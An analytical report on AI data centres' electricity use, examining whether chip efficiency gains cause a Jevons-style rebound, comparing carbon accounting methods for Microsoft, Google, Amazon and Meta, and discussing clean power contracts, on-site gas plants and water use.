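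At recent growth rates, electricity use would triple much sooner. It would triple in under two years if it grew 1.8-fold a year, and in 2028 even at the 50% growth the IEA measured for 2025. Five years of 1.8-fold annual growth would raise the electricity use of AI-focused data centres to about 2,800 TWh. That is almost 9% of the electricity the world generated in 2025 and three times what the IEA expects all data centres to use.

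Such growth would be very hard to sustain. If the power needed for AI chips doubled in 2026, the world would have to supply another 30 GW, and the United States would need more than 20 GW of that at its current share. BloombergNEF estimates that the American grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data centre demand in a year. The IEA's forecast therefore depends on a sharp slowdown in growth. There are good physical reasons to expect one, but Nvidia's sales in the quarter to October 2026 did not yet show it.

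Ostrovsky writes that American AI data centres could need 100 GW by 2030 if the trend continues. This would be close to the 120 GW that all American industry used on average in 2025. But reaching 100 GW only in 2030 would mean that growth had slowed. Ostrovsky says data centres' power requirements have roughly doubled every year. The American share of Epoch AI's 30 GW is already around 20 GW, and if it doubled every year, it would pass 100 GW in 2028.

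### How earlier forecasts turned out

Recent forecasts of data centre capacity have mostly been too low. In June 2025, S&P Global expected American data centres, including those that mine cryptocurrency, to need 58 GW from the grid by the end of the year, but they needed 64.4 GW. Actual capacity was 16% higher than BloombergNEF had forecast for the same date, with the largest miss in Texas.

Forecasters have since raised their figures for later years:

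| Forecast | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF: American capacity in 2035 | 78 GW (April 2025), 106 GW (December 2025) | 194 GW (July 2026) |
| Gartner: world electricity use in 2030 | 980 TWh (November 2025) | over 1,200 TWh (June 2026) |
| IEA: world electricity use in 2030 | 945 TWh (April 2025) | 950 TWh (April 2026) |

BloombergNEF raised its forecast by a factor of about 2.5 in 15 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*. Gartner has also revised its forecasts for later years, but its estimate of consumption in 2025 has barely changed from the 448 TWh given in Gartner (2025). EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* raised the forecast range for American data centres in 2030 by 60%.

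The IEA has hardly changed its central forecast, and the 17% growth in 2025 matched its projection. Its only significant revision was to lower the near-term part of its highest case, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article by a reviewer of the agency's 2025 report. But the agency's 2025 forecast for the United States, about 430 TWh in 2030, is a third lower than that of Smith and colleagues, who use a broadly similar method with newer shipment data.

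Some estimates have been too high. In December 2024, Berkeley Lab forecast that data centres would use 6.7–12% of American electricity by 2028. Smith and colleagues later updated that work, and their figure for 2024 was at the low end of the earlier range. Companies had bought fewer GPUs in 2023 and 2024 than the first data suggested, and experts said that the utilization of inference servers was much lower than the 40% the laboratory had assumed. Forecasts of how many AI chips companies will buy in 2030 have also fallen, by as much as half, but forecast spending has risen because each chip is becoming larger and more expensive.

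Capacity has thus tended to exceed forecasts, but in at least Berkeley Lab's case, electricity use was at the low end of the forecast range. Forecasters who correct their capacity estimates upward can still overestimate electricity use if many of the new servers are idle.

The latest capacity forecasts could also turn out too high. BloombergNEF raised its figures mainly because developers had announced another 101 GW of American projects since December 2025. Companies that have never built a data centre are developing 52 of the 100 largest projects, with a combined capacity of 87 GW. The lowest and highest estimates of American capacity in 2030 now differ by about 100 GW, more than twice what the country had at the end of 2025.

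## Whether efficiency itself raises demand

AI hardware's electricity use grows by at least 50% a year, even though chips keep getting more efficient. As with training, these two trends alone don't show that efficiency caused any of the growth.

Economists measure the rebound effect as the part of an expected saving that extra use cancels:

rebound = 1 − actual saving ÷ expected saving

Suppose a company uses 100 GWh a year and switches to chips that need half the energy for the same work. If it then uses 70 GWh, it has saved 30 of the expected 50 GWh, and the rebound is 40%. At 100 GWh the rebound is 100%, and anything above that is called backfire. This calculation assumes that the company did more work only because its chips were more efficient. If it would have done 40% more work anyway, it would have used 140 GWh on the old chips, so using the same 70 GWh on the new ones is the full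 50% saving, with no rebound.

### Jevons and the three kinds of rebound

The English economist William Stanley Jevons described how efficiency can raise demand in *The Coal Question* (1865). James Watt's steam engine did more work with each tonne of coal, which made steam power cheaper. Industry found more uses for steam power, and coal consumption rose. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes a passage in which Jevons called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to equate economical use of fuel with lower consumption.

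In the 1980s the economists Daniel Khazzoom and Leonard Brookes revived the argument. According to *A Simple extension of Dematerialization Theory* (2016), they and Jevons considered backfire inevitable, while other economists deny that it happens. Later theoretical work has shown only that backfire is a reasonable hypothesis. Whether it occurs depends on how strongly demand responds to cost, which differs between products.

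*From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) applies three standard categories of rebound effect to AI. Direct rebound means that people use more of a product because efficiency made it cheaper, as when cheaper computing leads a company to run more AI agents. Indirect rebound means that the savings are spent on something else that uses energy, which for a company might be new AI-enabled speakers or phones. Economy-wide rebound comes from changes in what whole industries produce and consume.

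Economy-wide effects could be larger than AI's own electricity use. The IEA estimates that economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1–4%, and that known uses of AI could save about 3% of final energy consumption if companies adopted them widely. These estimates cover AI as a whole, and only part of these effects can be attributed to more efficient chips, to the extent that they caused AI to spread. Direct rebound is easier to calculate than these economy-wide effects.

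### The condition for backfire

Two numbers determine direct rebound. The first is the elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage by which use rises when the cost of computing falls by 1%. The second is electricity's share of that cost, s.

If chips become 1% more efficient, each operation takes about 1% less electricity. Since electricity is only a share s of the cost, the whole cost of an operation falls by s%. Users respond by running e × s% more operations. Total energy use therefore rises by e × s% because of the extra operations and falls by 1% because each takes less energy:

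change in energy use ≈ (e × s − 1)%

Backfire requires e × s to exceed 1. If electricity is 10% of the cost, e has to be above 10, so a 1% price cut would have to raise use by more than 10%. If coal had been half the cost of steam power, an elasticity above 2 would have been enough.

The 10% is an assumption. A reader commenting on Andy Masley's blog gave about that share for GPU computing and concluded that the Jevons paradox is very unlikely to apply to AI, but cited no source. A rough calculation gives a similar share. An Nvidia Blackwell chip costs about $40,000, based on Epoch AI's sales data. If it draws 40–65% of its rated 1,200 watts for five years, and the rest of the data centre uses the same amount per chip, the total is 42,000 to 68,000 kWh. At an assumed 8 cents per kWh, the electricity costs $3,400 to $5,500, or 8–12% of the combined cost of chip and electricity. Including the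 cost of the rest of the server and the building would make the share smaller.

*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) gives improved efficiency and elastic demand as the two conditions for direct rebound. Economists usually call demand elastic when e is above 1, but any e above zero produces some rebound. With e at 1 and s at 10%, extra use would cancel a tenth of the saving.

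### Why the formula understates the effect of new chips

The formula suits improvements that save only electricity, such as better cooling. New chips reduce both the energy and the purchase price of each operation, because shorter number formats and finer manufacturing let the same area of silicon perform more operations.

If a 1% cut in the energy an operation uses lowers its whole cost by 1%, e only has to exceed 1 for backfire to occur. Users then spend more in total on computing than before the price fell.

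Recent chips have done slightly better than this. Each year, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more compute, and the efficiency of leading chips has improved by about 40%. Suppose an operation costs 100 units, 10 for electricity and 90 for everything else. A year later, the electricity costs 10 ÷ 1.4, or 7.1, and the rest costs 90 ÷ 1.49, or 60.4, so the total has fallen by 32%. At these rates, energy use rises if e is above about 0.86. If efficiency improves by only 23% a year, as it has for the average Nvidia chip, the threshold drops to about 0.55, because the price then falls much faster than the energy per operation.

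These thresholds are probably too low, since they are correct only if buildings, networks and staff get cheaper as fast as chips do. But the right threshold for a new generation of chips is much closer to 1 than to 10.

The same numbers show why growth in electricity use is not evidence of backfire. For three values of e, the table divides the 2.5-fold yearly growth in compute sold into the part due to lower cost and the part due to all other causes.

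| Elasticity e | Yearly growth in compute due to lower cost | Yearly growth due to other causes | Effect of better, cheaper chips on power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2× | 2.1× | 13% less |
| 1.0 | 1.5× | 1.7× | 6% more |
| 2.3 | 2.5× | 1.0× | 76% more |

In the first row, the power of new chips would have grown 2.1-fold without the improvements, so the improvements saved electricity. In the last row, demand would not have grown at all without them. Both rows are consistent with the actual 1.8-fold growth in power, and telling them apart requires an estimate of e.

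### How strongly AI use responds to price

The best available estimate comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), a study of OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to AI models from many companies. Several companies often sell the same open model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download and run. For each such model, the study compared the price each company charged with the number of tokens it served per day, so differences in the models' abilities could not distort the result. The study also corrected for trends in each model's popularity and for lasting differences between sellers.

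When a seller cut its price by 1%, its customers used about 1.11% more tokens. A calculation that ignored differences between models gave 0.55%, because better models are both more expensive and more popular. The 1.11 estimate has a standard error of 0.22, so the true value could plausibly be between about 0.7 and 1.5.

The estimate of 1.11 is also higher than the elasticity of the whole market, because a seller that cuts its price takes some customers from competitors, which wouldn't happen if all sellers cut their prices together. OpenRouter's software also directs some requests to cheaper sellers automatically, so part of the response isn't a decision by users. Demirer and colleagues therefore conclude that the Jevons paradox has limited scope in the short run. If the elasticity of the whole market is well below 1.11, it may also be below the 0.86 threshold, in which case better chips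 would save electricity, at least at first.

Demand could respond much more strongly over several years. A company that learns today that AI has become cheaper may need months to build a product around it, and the study's day-to-day comparisons can't capture that delayed demand. The researchers point out that the very large growth in tokens is consistent with a strong long-run response.

In the available long-run data, prices and model capabilities change together. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. Weekly use rose from 12 billion tokens to 164 trillion, while the price of a given level of quality fell by about 70% a year. If lower prices had caused all this growth, the price elasticity of demand, e, would be about 3, and better chips would cause a strong backfire.

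But lower prices can't have caused all of this growth. OpenRouter was a small platform in early 2024, and its paid revenue grew faster than that of the largest AI developers, so part of its growth came from customers who were new to the platform. The fall in price also came almost entirely from new models, not from price cuts on existing ones. A customer who switches to a new model gets both new abilities and a lower price for the same quality, and the data don't show which led to more use. The study could not even establish whether lower prices make individual requests longer or shorter.

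The same problem affects popular accounts of the paradox. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, sees "Jevons paradox in action". The consulting firm Bain found that the cost of tokens halved during 2025 while the number used grew by 450%. That would imply an e of about 2.5 if price were the only cause. But Bain attributes the growth to companies upgrading to better models and to agents using more tokens per request as they take on harder tasks. Both changes are largely effects of new abilities.

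Spending is also a poor guide to electricity use. Halving the price and using 5.5 times as many tokens raises spending 2.75-fold. If energy per token fell tenfold over the same year, the rate the IEA gives for AI tasks, electricity use would have fallen by almost half.

### Sites with a fixed power supply

The elasticity formula assumes that companies can buy as much electricity as they want at the going price. Many data centres can't, because the local grid limits how much they may draw. At such a site the amount of computing follows directly from efficiency:

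computing = available power × operations per joule

If the owner of a full 100-megawatt site replaces its chips with ones that are 40% more efficient, the site can do 40% more computing and still draw 100 megawatts. If the owner can sell or use the additional computing, the site saves no electricity and the rebound is 100%, regardless of electricity's share of costs.

Power is worth more to such an owner than the price it pays for electricity. Another megawatt would let the company install more chips and earn more revenue, so it has a strong reason to buy efficient chips even if electricity is only a tenth of its costs. It also has a reason to get around the limit on its power supply. The IEA reports that American developers facing slow grid connections are planning their own gas-fired power plants, although a reliable supply requires 30–70% more generating capacity than the data centre needs.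 About a fifth of the projects the agency tracks by satellite have started clearing land or building.

Electricity use at a full site doesn't show whether efficiency raises electricity use across the industry. The company might use the extra 40% of computing to postpone building another data centre, which would save electricity elsewhere. Or the higher revenue per megawatt might make more sites profitable, which would raise the industry's total. If power is scarce everywhere, its supply sets the total, and efficiency determines only how much computing companies get from it.

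A shortage of chips has a similar effect. While buyers take every chip factories can make, stronger demand raises prices and lengthens waits before it raises electricity use. Sales in these years are therefore weak evidence of how buyers would respond to lower costs if chips were plentiful.

### Spending the savings on larger models

AI developers can also use efficiency gains to train larger models. In *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat found that training energy is rising. They suggest that this is a "producer rebound", in which the extra demand comes from a product's maker rather than its users.

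A developer with a fixed budget has an elasticity of exactly 1, since it spends the same amount when costs fall and gets more computing. If the cost of an operation falls by 32%, the budget buys 1.48 times as many operations. On chips that are 1.4 times as efficient, these use 6% more energy than before, so even with a fixed budget the extra computing cancels the whole saving.

Efficiency gains alone do not explain the growth in training compute. The compute used to train leading language models has grown 5-fold a year, while a fixed budget would allow only 1.48-fold growth. Most of the rest must have come from larger budgets, and better value for money may be only part of the reason developers raised them.

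### Facebook's data centres

*Sustainable AI* (Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2022) is one of the few accounts from inside a company. It covers AI at Facebook, now Meta, between about 2019 and 2021. Engineers there cut the power needed for AI by an average of 20% every six months by improving the models, the software that runs them, the data centres and the chips.

Four successive cuts of 20% should have reduced power use by 59% over two years. The researchers report that it fell by only 28.5%, because the company kept adding AI infrastructure. Training capacity grew 2.9-fold in a year and a half, and capacity for running finished models grew 2.5-fold. The researchers call this an example of the Jevons paradox, in which efficiency encourages new uses of AI.

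The figures don't show backfire. If power fell by 28.5% from its starting level, Facebook did about 1.75 times as much work as before, and the rebound was at most 52%, even if efficiency caused all the additional work. The paper also says that overall electricity demand for AI kept rising, which is hard to reconcile with a fall from the starting level. The 28.5% may instead be an estimated saving relative to what Facebook would have used without the improvements, whereas backfire would be an increase.

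Facebook's engineers cut the energy used by a language model for translation more than 800-fold by storing frequent results, moving the work to GPUs and improving the software. Greater use would have cancelled this saving only if the company had run the model 800 times as often. That is very unlikely, because the number of predictions that all its AI models made each day only somewhat more than doubled in three years. Efficiency may still have encouraged Facebook to build other models, and its recommendation models became 20 times as large between 2019 and 2021. But the paper has no comparison with a similar company, or a part of Facebook, that did not become more efficient.

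Luccioni and colleagues also infer rebound from trends. They write that AI is no exception to direct rebound and point out that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million GPUs in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, despite better efficiency. But shipments would have risen even if efficiency had no effect on demand. Elsewhere they call it only "highly plausible" that efficiency increases AI's total use of resources, which is closer to what their evidence supports. Few studies have measured the effect. The 2026 review *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* found that research on AI's wider environmental effects is limited and mostly conceptual. Only 31% of the studies it reviewed on those effects address rebound.

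### Other explanations for the growth

Koomey and Masanet, in *Understanding AI Energy Use*, reject the Jevons explanation for the current boom. They agree that demand for AI is outpacing efficiency but attribute this to the rapid spread of a new technology, not to efficiency itself. Some evidence fits their view. Major AI providers reported that active users had tripled in a year and revenue had grown fivefold, and many of the new users had not tried AI before. Investment also rose for reasons other than cheaper chips, as companies competed to build the best models.

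However, efficiency is difficult to separate from the spread of AI. The price of using a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years, according to Demirer and colleagues. At the old price, many current products would be too expensive to offer, especially free ones and agents that process millions of tokens. Efficiency may therefore have been necessary for people to use AI as much as they do, even if it did little to make them interested in it. Koomey and Masanet do not estimate how fast AI would have spread at constant prices.

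They also describe the reverse effect, in which rising demand leads companies to improve efficiency. Early in the AI boom, companies bought whatever hardware they could get, and began to concentrate on efficiency when power and chips became scarce. Similarly, after data centres' electricity use roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, operators made a strong effort to save energy, and growth slowed. Where this happens, demand and efficiency will increase together even without any rebound.

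The plateau in electricity use that followed the boom is also ambiguous. From 2010 to 2018, data centres did 6.5 times as much computing with 6% more electricity. If lower costs caused all the additional computing, the rebound was slightly above 100%. If people would have wanted the computing anyway, there was no rebound, and electricity use would have risen more than sixfold without the efficiency gains.

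Demand could also saturate, because people can read only so much text and models are already good enough for some tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model loses half its share of use to newer ones within nine weeks in programming, but loses none in translation. Translators seem to have little need for better models, so they may respond to further efficiency gains by spending less. But programming accounts for half of the tokens that OpenRouter classifies by use, and programmers' demand for better models shows no sign of ending.

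*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* argues that such saturation belongs to an earlier period. When computers did a limited set of tasks, a more efficient computer used less energy, but reasoning models can almost always use more computing to improve an answer. Agents also keep working when nobody is reading their output. Someone still has to pay for this computing, however. Rogelberg reports that Uber spent its 2026 AI budget in four months and then limited each employee to $1,500 a month. Such a limit caps spending but not computing, because employees can use more tokens for the same money each time the price falls.

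Koomey and Masanet also warn that a few years of rapid growth are a poor basis for forecasts in a field that changes so quickly. Physics Today's *Will AI's growth create an explosion of energy consumption?* (2024) describes a French think tank's claim that watching half an hour of Netflix emitted as much carbon as driving 6.4 km. The correct distance was 9 to 91 metres. In the same article, Koomey compared AI to the dot-com boom and doubted that AI would take over the whole economy.

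Cautious forecasts have also been wrong. The article cites a 2023 forecast by the equipment maker Schneider Electric that AI would account for 15–20% of data centres' power by 2028, but Gartner estimates that AI servers already used 21% of data centres' electricity in 2025.

### Data that could separate cause from coincidence

Koomey and Masanet call for test cases and controlled experiments that measure energy use before and after a change. To measure rebound, an AI provider could charge a random group of customers less for a year or more. Since all customers would have the same model, any difference in use between this group and the rest would be due to price. The provider would have to report electricity as well as tokens, because the energy used per token can vary widely.

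An experiment with existing customers would miss companies that start using AI only because it has become cheap. To include them, a provider could vary its prices between regions and count new customers in each. Sudden price cuts on existing models are a weaker substitute. They change the price while the model stays the same, but they are rare. Zhang and colleagues found that the prices of closed models, which only their developers or licensed partners can offer, change in less than 5% of months.

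Testing the effect of scarce power requires records from individual data centres. Operators could compare full sites with sites that have spare grid capacity, before and after both receive more efficient chips. If the full sites do more computing at constant power while the others use less electricity, scarce power is causing the rebound. The comparison would also need to include the operator's plans for new sites, since the electricity savings at one site are lost if its profits pay for another that the company would not otherwise have built.

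## Carbon emissions and the supply of clean electricity

Emissions from running AI hardware grow as fast as its electricity use unless that electricity gets cleaner. The grids that supply data centres are getting cleaner by a few per cent a year, far too slowly to offset growth in electricity use of 50% or more. Technology companies report much lower emissions than those calculated from the grids they use, because accounting rules let them subtract the clean power they buy.

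### Three ways to count the same electricity

Microsoft's data centre site in Boydton, Virginia, shows how much the accounting method matters. The site used 3.11 TWh in the year to June 2025, an average of 355 megawatts, according to Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026).

The location-based method multiplies electricity use by the average carbon intensity of the local grid. Microsoft's North American electricity averaged 300 grams per kWh by this method. At that rate, Boydton's electricity use caused about 935,000 tonnes of emissions.

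Under the market-based method, a company's reported emissions also depend on the clean power it has bought. A wind or solar farm typically receives a certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates. A company that buys the certificate can count one megawatt-hour of its own use as free of emissions, even if the power came from a gas plant. Microsoft bought enough clean power to report emissions of only 1,232 tonnes for all its electricity in North America. Boydton's share would be about 180 tonnes.

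The marginal method counts emissions from the power plants that run more because of the data centre. These are often gas plants, since wind and solar farms usually already produce as much as the weather allows. If gas plants supplied all the extra power and emitted an assumed 400 grams per kWh, Boydton would cause about 1.25 million tonnes of emissions. The real rate changes from hour to hour, from almost nothing when wind farms have spare power to about 1,000 grams when coal plants supply the extra power.

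| Method | Carbon intensity (g/kWh) | Boydton's emissions (tonnes a year) | Effect of using 10% less electricity (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location-based | 300 | 935,000 | −93,000 |
| Market-based | 0.06 | 180 | −18 |
| Marginal (assuming gas) | 400 | 1,250,000 | −125,000 |

If more efficient chips cut Boydton's electricity use by 10%, gas plants would emit about 125,000 tonnes less, but Microsoft's market-based figure would fall by only 18 tonnes. A company that tracks only market-based emissions would therefore record almost none of the reduction from saving electricity.

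Over several years, emissions also depend on which power plants get built. A long-term contract that makes a new wind farm possible reduces emissions, because the farm replaces power from gas or coal. Buying certificates from an existing wind farm usually has little effect on emissions, since the farm would have run anyway. Critics have long called this practice greenwashing (S&P Global, 2026).

Two companies can count the same clean power if one claims a wind farm's output through certificates and the other uses a grid average that still includes the wind farm. Some grid averages leave out power already claimed by others, but Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* for Google's parent company, Alphabet, warns that comprehensive figures of this kind exist only for Europe, so double counting is possible elsewhere.

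### What the largest companies report

The table shows emissions from purchased electricity under both methods, in millions of tonnes. The last column shows each company's total reported emissions, including those of its suppliers, and uses market-based figures for electricity.

| Company and year | Electricity (TWh) | Location-based | Market-based | Change in total footprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
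| Google, 2025 | 43.6 | 15.1 | 2.8 | up over 80% since 2019 |
| Microsoft, year to June 2025 | 37.0 | 12.0 | 2.7 | up 62% since 2020 |
| Amazon, 2025 | 63–67 (estimate) | 21.8 | 3.7 | up 58% since 2019 |
| Meta, 2024 | 17–18 (estimate) | 6.0 | 0.001 | up 45% in 2025 alone |

Google's electricity figure comes from New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year*, and the figure for its footprint growth comes from Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*. The location-based figures for Amazon come from Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report*, and those for Meta come from Meta's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* (2025). The electricity estimates for Amazon and Meta assume that their grids are about as carbon-intensive as Google's and Microsoft's, at 325 to 347 grams per kWh.

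The four companies' combined location-based emissions were about 55 million tonnes, six times their market-based emissions. Location-based figures are better for judging whether efficiency has kept pace with demand, because certificates don't affect them. Microsoft's location-based emissions rose 2.8-fold in five years, while its electricity use rose 3.4-fold. Google used about 3.5 times as much electricity in 2025 as in 2019.

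Google, Microsoft and Amazon each report 100% renewable electricity but also millions of tonnes of market-based emissions, because the two figures follow different rules. Google and Microsoft count the renewable power already in their local grids towards the 100%. Amazon sometimes buys clean power in a different place from where it uses electricity, and market-based accounting generally credits only purchases in the same market.

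Most of the remaining market-based emissions come from Asia, where clean power is harder to buy. The Asia-Pacific region accounts for 15% of Alphabet's location-based emissions but 67% of its market-based ones. For Microsoft, Asia's shares are 26% and 76%.

Changes in purchasing can also make market-based emissions jump. Microsoft's rose tenfold in one year, from 0.26 to 2.7 million tonnes, although its electricity use rose only 24%. Its total footprint rose 27% in the same year, but would have risen 12% if its market-based electricity emissions had stayed level. In February 2025, the company had stopped buying short-term certificates from existing projects and stopped counting them in its accounts.

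### How much comes from AI

These company totals cover search, email, ordinary cloud services and offices as well as AI hardware, and Amazon's also include its delivery network. Trellis' *Amazon stays stubborn on net zero pledge* notes that Amazon doesn't report emissions separately for its cloud division. Microsoft now publishes electricity use by location, but only for data centres it owns, which used about 16 of the company's 37 TWh.

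The IEA expects data centres' emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, which implies about 175 million tonnes today. Dividing that by the 485 TWh they used in 2025 gives an average of about 360 grams per kWh. If AI accelerators and their servers used 50 to 155 TWh, running them at that average caused roughly 20 to 55 million tonnes of emissions.

AI has also increased the companies' supply-chain emissions. Axios attributes much of the 18% rise in Google's footprint in 2025 to making AI hardware. At both Microsoft and Amazon, emissions from capital goods rose by more than 40% in the latest year. Capital goods include servers and data centre construction, but also other equipment and buildings, so AI chips account for only part of the increase.

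### What became of the climate targets

Microsoft still aims to remove more carbon from the atmosphere than it emits by 2030. This requires cutting its supply-chain emissions by more than half from their 2020 level, but by its own criteria they have risen 41%.

Google aims for net-zero emissions by 2030, along with carbon-free electricity for its entire business. It now says these goals are "getting harder" to reach, according to ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”*. The footprint it measures against these goals excludes emissions from certain purchases of food and other goods and services, according to the news site ESG Dive. Google counts 11.6 million tonnes of supply-chain emissions, while Alphabet's full inventory has 15.9 million.

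Amazon has kept its target of net-zero emissions by 2040. Its sustainability chief, Kara Hurst, expects data centre construction to keep raising emissions for years (McDonnell, 2026, *Amazon’s rising carbon footprint ‘not a one-year story,’ CSO says*). An employee group accuses Amazon of lobbying for weaker carbon accounting rules, according to GeekWire's *The cost of the AI boom*.

Meta has gone furthest in questioning its target of net-zero emissions across its value chain in 2030. *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (Clancy, 2026) reports that the company may change the date because AI has grown faster than it assumed when it made the pledge. The news came with a 45% rise in Meta's emissions, reported in *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%* (Harder, 2026).

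### How fast grids would have to get cleaner

Emissions stay constant if carbon intensity falls by the same factor as electricity use rises:

required yearly fall in carbon intensity = 1 − 1 ÷ growth factor of electricity

If electricity use grows 1.5-fold in a year, carbon intensity has to fall by 1 − 1 ÷ 1.5, or 33%, to keep emissions from rising. The last column of the table shows how long it would take at each rate to get from the American average of 384 grams per kWh to Norway's 29 grams, at which point there would be little left to cut.

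| Yearly growth in electricity | Example | Required yearly fall in carbon intensity | Time from 384 to 29 g/kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | All data centres in 2025 | 15% | 16 years |
| 25% | AI-focused data centres, IEA forecast to 2030 | 20% | 12 years |
| 37% | Google in 2025 | 27% | 8 years |
| 50% | AI-focused data centres in 2025 | 33% | 6 years |
| 80% | Rated power of each year's new AI chips | 44% | 4 years |

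Real grids have improved much more slowly. Dividing Microsoft's location-based emissions in each region by its electricity use there gives the average carbon intensity of the grids it uses:

| Region | Year to June 2020 (g/kWh) | Year to June 2025 (g/kWh) | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 356 | 300 | 3.3% |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 404 | 254 | 8.8% |
| Asia | 658 | 572 | 2.8% |
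| Latin America | 140 | 122 | 2.7% |
| All regions | 402 | 325 | 4.2% |

Microsoft's electricity use grew 28% a year over this period, so carbon intensity would have had to fall 22% a year to keep emissions constant. Even the fastest regional improvement was less than half that. The figures depend partly on where Microsoft built its data centres, and official grid data are one to three years old, so they may not reflect recent changes.

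The IEA's path to 350 million tonnes of emissions from data centres in 2035 also involves only a slow fall in carbon intensity, of roughly 2% a year. Its earlier forecast implies that data centres will use at least 1,140 TWh that year, and dividing the emissions by that figure gives about 300 grams per kWh. The agency expects data centres to cause only about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions in 2035, mainly because it expects growth in their electricity use to slow. If electricity use by AI-focused data centres instead grew 1.8-fold each year, it would reach 2,800 TWh in 2030, and those data centres alone would emit about a billion tonnes at today's carbon intensity.

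### Clean power contracts

Technology companies are among the largest buyers of clean power. Google signed contracts for over 12 gigawatts in 2025, more than in the previous two years combined, according to Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026). Amazon has contracts for 42 gigawatts, though some of the projects are still under development.

These capacities aren't directly comparable with those of data centres, because wind and solar farms produce much less than their maximum over a year. Microsoft's *A milestone achievement in our journey to carbon negative* says that its 40 gigawatts of contracts could supply about 10 million American homes. That would be roughly 109 TWh a year, or 31% of what the plants would produce running at full power all year.

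Microsoft's electricity use would reach 109 TWh around the end of 2029 if it kept growing 28% a year. Only 19 of the 40 gigawatts it has contracted are running so far, and the company expects the rest over the next five years. Microsoft could therefore be using all the electricity from these contracts by about the time the last plants open.

Clean power also has to be available when data centres need it. Google buys enough renewable energy each year to match all the electricity it uses. By its stricter measure, which compares use and supply on each grid hour by hour, about 66% of its electricity was carbon-free in 2024. That share hardly changed in 2025, but total use rose 37%, so the amount not matched by carbon-free supply grew from about 11 to 15 TWh. Google has started buying certificates that record the hour of generation, which S&P Global describes as a departure from traditional renewable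 energy purchasing.

### Gas plants at data centres

Some companies are building their own gas plants because grid connections take too long. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas capacity to be powering data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. If these plants ran at half their capacity on average, they would generate 66 to 118 TWh a year and, at 500 grams per kWh, emit 33 to 59 million tonnes. The load and emission rate are assumptions, but emissions in this range would add substantially to the roughly 175 million tonnes a year that data centres cause now.

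On-site gas plants may not always be faster than waiting for the grid, because manufacturers can't keep up with orders for gas turbines, which rose 70% in 2025. But a company that finds turbines can build quickly. xAI used them to open a 140-megawatt data centre in 122 days, according to Ostrovsky. Levels of nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant that can worsen respiratory diseases, then rose in nearby parts of Memphis.

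The large companies' accounts barely show the shift to on-site gas generation yet. On-site generation of all kinds supplied only 0.02 TWh of Google's electricity in 2025. Trellis' *Microsoft adjusts climate agenda as emissions leap* reports that Microsoft plans gas generators for several proposed projects. If a company burns the gas itself, the emissions count as direct emissions, which it can't cancel with renewable electricity certificates.

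Ostrovsky estimates that nonrenewable sources supplied roughly 60% of data centres' energy in 2020 and 65% in 2026, and attributes the rise to gas turbines. Ostrovsky's overview doesn't explain how Epoch AI calculated these shares. It compares them with 57% for the American grid, which is close to the grid's share of fossil fuels alone. If the data centre figures also include nuclear power, which is nonrenewable but nearly carbon-free, the comparison is misleading. A higher nonrenewable share also need not mean higher carbon intensity, since gas emits much less than coal. Even if all the nonrenewable energy were equally polluting, an increase from 60% to 65% would raise emissions per kWh by only 8%, much less than a year's growth in electricity use adds to total emissions.

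Data centres could avoid the need for some new power plants by using less electricity at peak times. Ostrovsky reports that cutting their yearly use by 0.25%, with the cuts made at those times, could free 76 gigawatts of capacity on the American grid. Operators would have to slow or pause computing, which is technically difficult and leaves expensive chips idle.

### Water

Data centres use water mainly for cooling. Alphabet consumed 10.9 billion gallons (41 billion litres) in 2025, not counting water used by the power plants that supply it. Consumption rose 34% from the year before, almost as fast as electricity use, so water use per kWh fell by only about 2%. Water use per kWh varies widely with climate and cooling design. Microsoft's sites in Phoenix withdrew about 1 litre per kWh in the year to June 2025, nine times as much as those in Boydton.

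### Savings in other industries

AI can also save energy elsewhere, for example by controlling heating systems or industrial processes. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules a year by 2035. That is about 3,600 TWh, more than seven times the electricity that all data centres used in 2025, though much of the energy saved would be fuel rather than electricity.

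The estimate assumes that industries overcome several barriers. Energy companies told the IEA that a lack of digital skills is the largest one. Data are also hard to obtain, since open data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption, and much equipment has no digital controls.

Google says that nine of its products, including thermostats and fuel-efficient routes in Google Maps, helped others avoid 41 million tonnes of emissions in 2025. That is about twice Alphabet's own market-based footprint, but it can't simply be subtracted from that footprint. The 41 million tonnes is an estimate of how much more customers would have emitted without the products, and some might have saved energy anyway.

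These savings depend on what people use computing for, not on how efficient the hardware is. A program that improves a building's heating saves as much fuel on an old chip as on a new one. Ostrovsky adds that many of the potential savings would come from traditional machine learning rather than the large language models behind most of the growth in AI's energy use, so industries could get many of them without most of the new AI hardware.
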